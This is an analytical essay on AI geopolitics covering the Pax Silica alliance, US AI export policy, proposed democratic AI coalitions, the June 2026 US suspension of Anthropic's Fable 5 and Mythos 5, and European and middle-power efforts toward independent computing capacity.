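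Pax Silica has produced few practical results, though it is only a year old and a factory takes longer than that to build. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that in June Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg cited two projects, PAX Pass and Foundry School, as tangible outcomes. The first industrial site is supposed to be a 4,000-acre hub in the Philippines, but the Philippine government had not signed the agreement by mid-November. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a controversy over possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities.

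The ten signatories of the November declaration in San Francisco include two autocracies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, so membership does not depend on being a democracy. Supply chains explain the choice of members better. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and the UAE offers capital and electricity. But Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, began only as a guest, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and did not sign the declaration. No EU country signed it either, although the Netherlands supplies the most important chipmaking machines. Willingness to work with the current US government seems to explain the list best.

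### Selling American AI, or sharing it among democracies

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, deals with customers more than with suppliers. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department consults other agencies and chooses among the proposals, and the winners get help with government loans and guarantees. The order does not require buyers to be democracies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* discusses how middle powers should approach such exports, and he also helped write a proposal for how Washington could run such a programme. For most countries, buying is much cheaper than building an entire AI industry, but a country that bought everything from one supplier would have little protection if that supplier's government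 changed its mind.

Carnegie's researchers and Dario Amodei of Anthropic want coalitions that start with democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies approve each other's infrastructure investments faster, cooperate on minerals that China dominates, study AI safety together, and adopt common rules for reporting accidents. They want a larger share of AI development to happen in democracies, not faster development overall. At home, they want governments to shorten queues for permits and grid connections rather than subsidise a profitable industry. Much of this would benefit a country even if no others joined, so it is easier to start than an agreement to give up sales.

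Amodei's coalition would involve much deeper commitments. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules and help each other through unemployment caused by AI. They would also defend each other, for example by producing drones and sharing intelligence gathered with AI. Amodei says that every country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Yet he calls the Match Act a good first step, and that bill would let Washington overrule the elected Dutch government. The bill calls for negotiations first but backs them with an automatic penalty, so the two governments would not quite be coordinating as equals.

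| Arrangement | Does membership follow democracy? | Supply-chain position? | Alignment with Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking machines | By coincidence | Yes | Partly; the Dutch resist |
| Pax Silica | No | Partly | Mostly |
| American AI Exports Program | No | No, it seeks buyers | Mostly |
| Carnegie's coalition | Yes | Partly | Not required |
| Amodei's coalition | At first; later members must meet its standards | Partly | Not required |

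The arrangement that has done most to limit China's chip production has only three members, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which belong to it because their companies make the machines used to manufacture chips. A larger group would have more political weight, but it would also include more governments with nothing to withhold from China.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

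On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American export control order covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models remained available.

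The government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same result. That evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, but the government published nothing to contradict it.

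Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June, according to Free Press Journal. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, which ended the restrictions after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

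The order made no exception for democracies or American allies, so it treated a British doctor the same as an engineer in Beijing. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had exempted 18 close allies from most restrictions. Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that officials may have wanted to block Fable for everybody and used export controls because they were convenient. If so, allies lost access even though Washington was not targeting them.

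European politicians had talked for some time about an American "kill switch", the power to turn off technology that other countries depend on. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. The shutdown order probably did limited practical harm, because Fable had been on the market for only days and older models remained available. A similar order covering models that hospitals or armies had used for years would be far more serious.

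Allies agreed more about the danger than about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes some researchers who want huge joint investment in European AI and others who think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract might not have helped much in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of what it had promised customers. A trade agreement between governments could do more if Washington kept to it.

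Chinese models are another option. GMF cites reports that the best ones do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. A company that has downloaded one can also keep using it if relations with its maker deteriorate. Washington's attempt to keep a powerful model out of the wrong hands may therefore have made Chinese models more attractive.

Pax Silica gained members during the suspension, although Nolan had warned that the suspension could damage it. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the EU had joined, while the two models were still unavailable in Europe, and ten countries signed that week. But signing required little of them, so spending on independent capacity is a better measure of distrust.

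### Europe's search for independent capacity

Europe has been slow to build. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", large computing sites that it plans to support across the EU. That month OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. The Commission later delayed the call again, and by June 2026 nobody had started building a gigafactory.

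The Commission presented a larger plan on 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension. The plan is for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and software over ten years, but the Commission has not settled where the money will come from. If fully funded, the investment would average $49 billion a year, about 7 percent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters in 2026.

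One proposed law is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Growth of 17 to 25 percent a year is probably too slow to keep Europe's share of the world's AI compute from shrinking. The proposals would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 percent of cloud contracts. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

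Building data centres in Europe would not by itself prevent another cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that an American company could still have to switch off a model running in France. The council wants governments to reserve part of Europe's public computing power for European frontier models and to favour European suppliers when they buy. It also warns that new French data centres will do little for independence if big American technology companies use most of the capacity. Even France's largest AI campus has foreign backers, including Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX, according to Chatham House.

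Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether Europe should try to match American models. She told Nolan that smaller models might be enough if the difference in ability is only a few percentage points. This is reasonable for much office work, but less so for cyber defence, where an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw the defender missed.

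### South Korea, India and other middle powers

South Korea lacks large AI sites, but it has bargaining power because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the memory in American AI chips. Both companies make a large share of their memory in China, in factories that need American permission to import some equipment, so Washington and Beijing can each hurt them. South Korean data centres are slow to start running, partly because grid improvements are often late. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, which will increase both the country's computing power and its dependence on Nvidia.

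India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, at its own AI summit, and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. India offers a huge market and many engineers, but building there can be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a 100 MW site in Mumbai that began operating six years after the developer bought the land. People in India still disagree about relying on American AI, even though the country has joined an American initiative.

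Brookings argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not try. It says they need enough computing power of their own, the ability to move their work between suppliers, and something that others want. It sees the best opportunity in robotics and industrial AI, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have strong manufacturers and useful factory data.

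Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Pooling would spread the cost of a large site and give each member a backup. It would also recreate the kill-switch problem on a smaller scale, unless members agreed in advance that the host could not cut off the others. Members would still buy their best chips from American designers.

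### Could a bloc of democracies govern AI?

Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute thinks a coalition like Amodei's would lack the verification and legitimacy that any system for managing global risks needs. Inspectors must be able to see the places where danger might arise, including rival countries, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Developing countries may be the least prepared for such an attack, but in Amodei's plan they appear mainly as recipients of benefits.

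Amodei's partial answer is that the coalition would grow and might eventually include everyone. It could also start sooner than a worldwide agreement, because democracies that already trust each other could agree on tests for dangerous models while other governments were still negotiating what to discuss. But countries that joined later would be accepting rules written by others, which is what Ryan objects to.

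Ryan prefers a treaty modelled on nuclear arms control, with international inspectors who deal with rivals as well as friends. He admits that verification can fail. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the ban on biological weapons. AI would be harder to inspect than uranium in some ways, since a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agreement could more plausibly limit big training runs than the use of finished models.

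Nuclear history also offers a precedent for a narrower kind of cooperation. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union was one of the first seven members, alongside the United States and five of its allies. They cooperated during the Cold War because each could export nuclear technology and none wanted more nuclear powers. An equivalent group for AI might include China in rules against helping terrorists build biological weapons, even while its other members restricted China's access to chips.

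Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying what frontier developers do. The Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to all members, but neither can carry out inspections. The Trump administration also opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. Direct talks between the US and China have gone further on incident reporting, but most countries have no part in them. None of these arrangements could enforce limits on development without inspectors inside Chinese and American data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to let them in.
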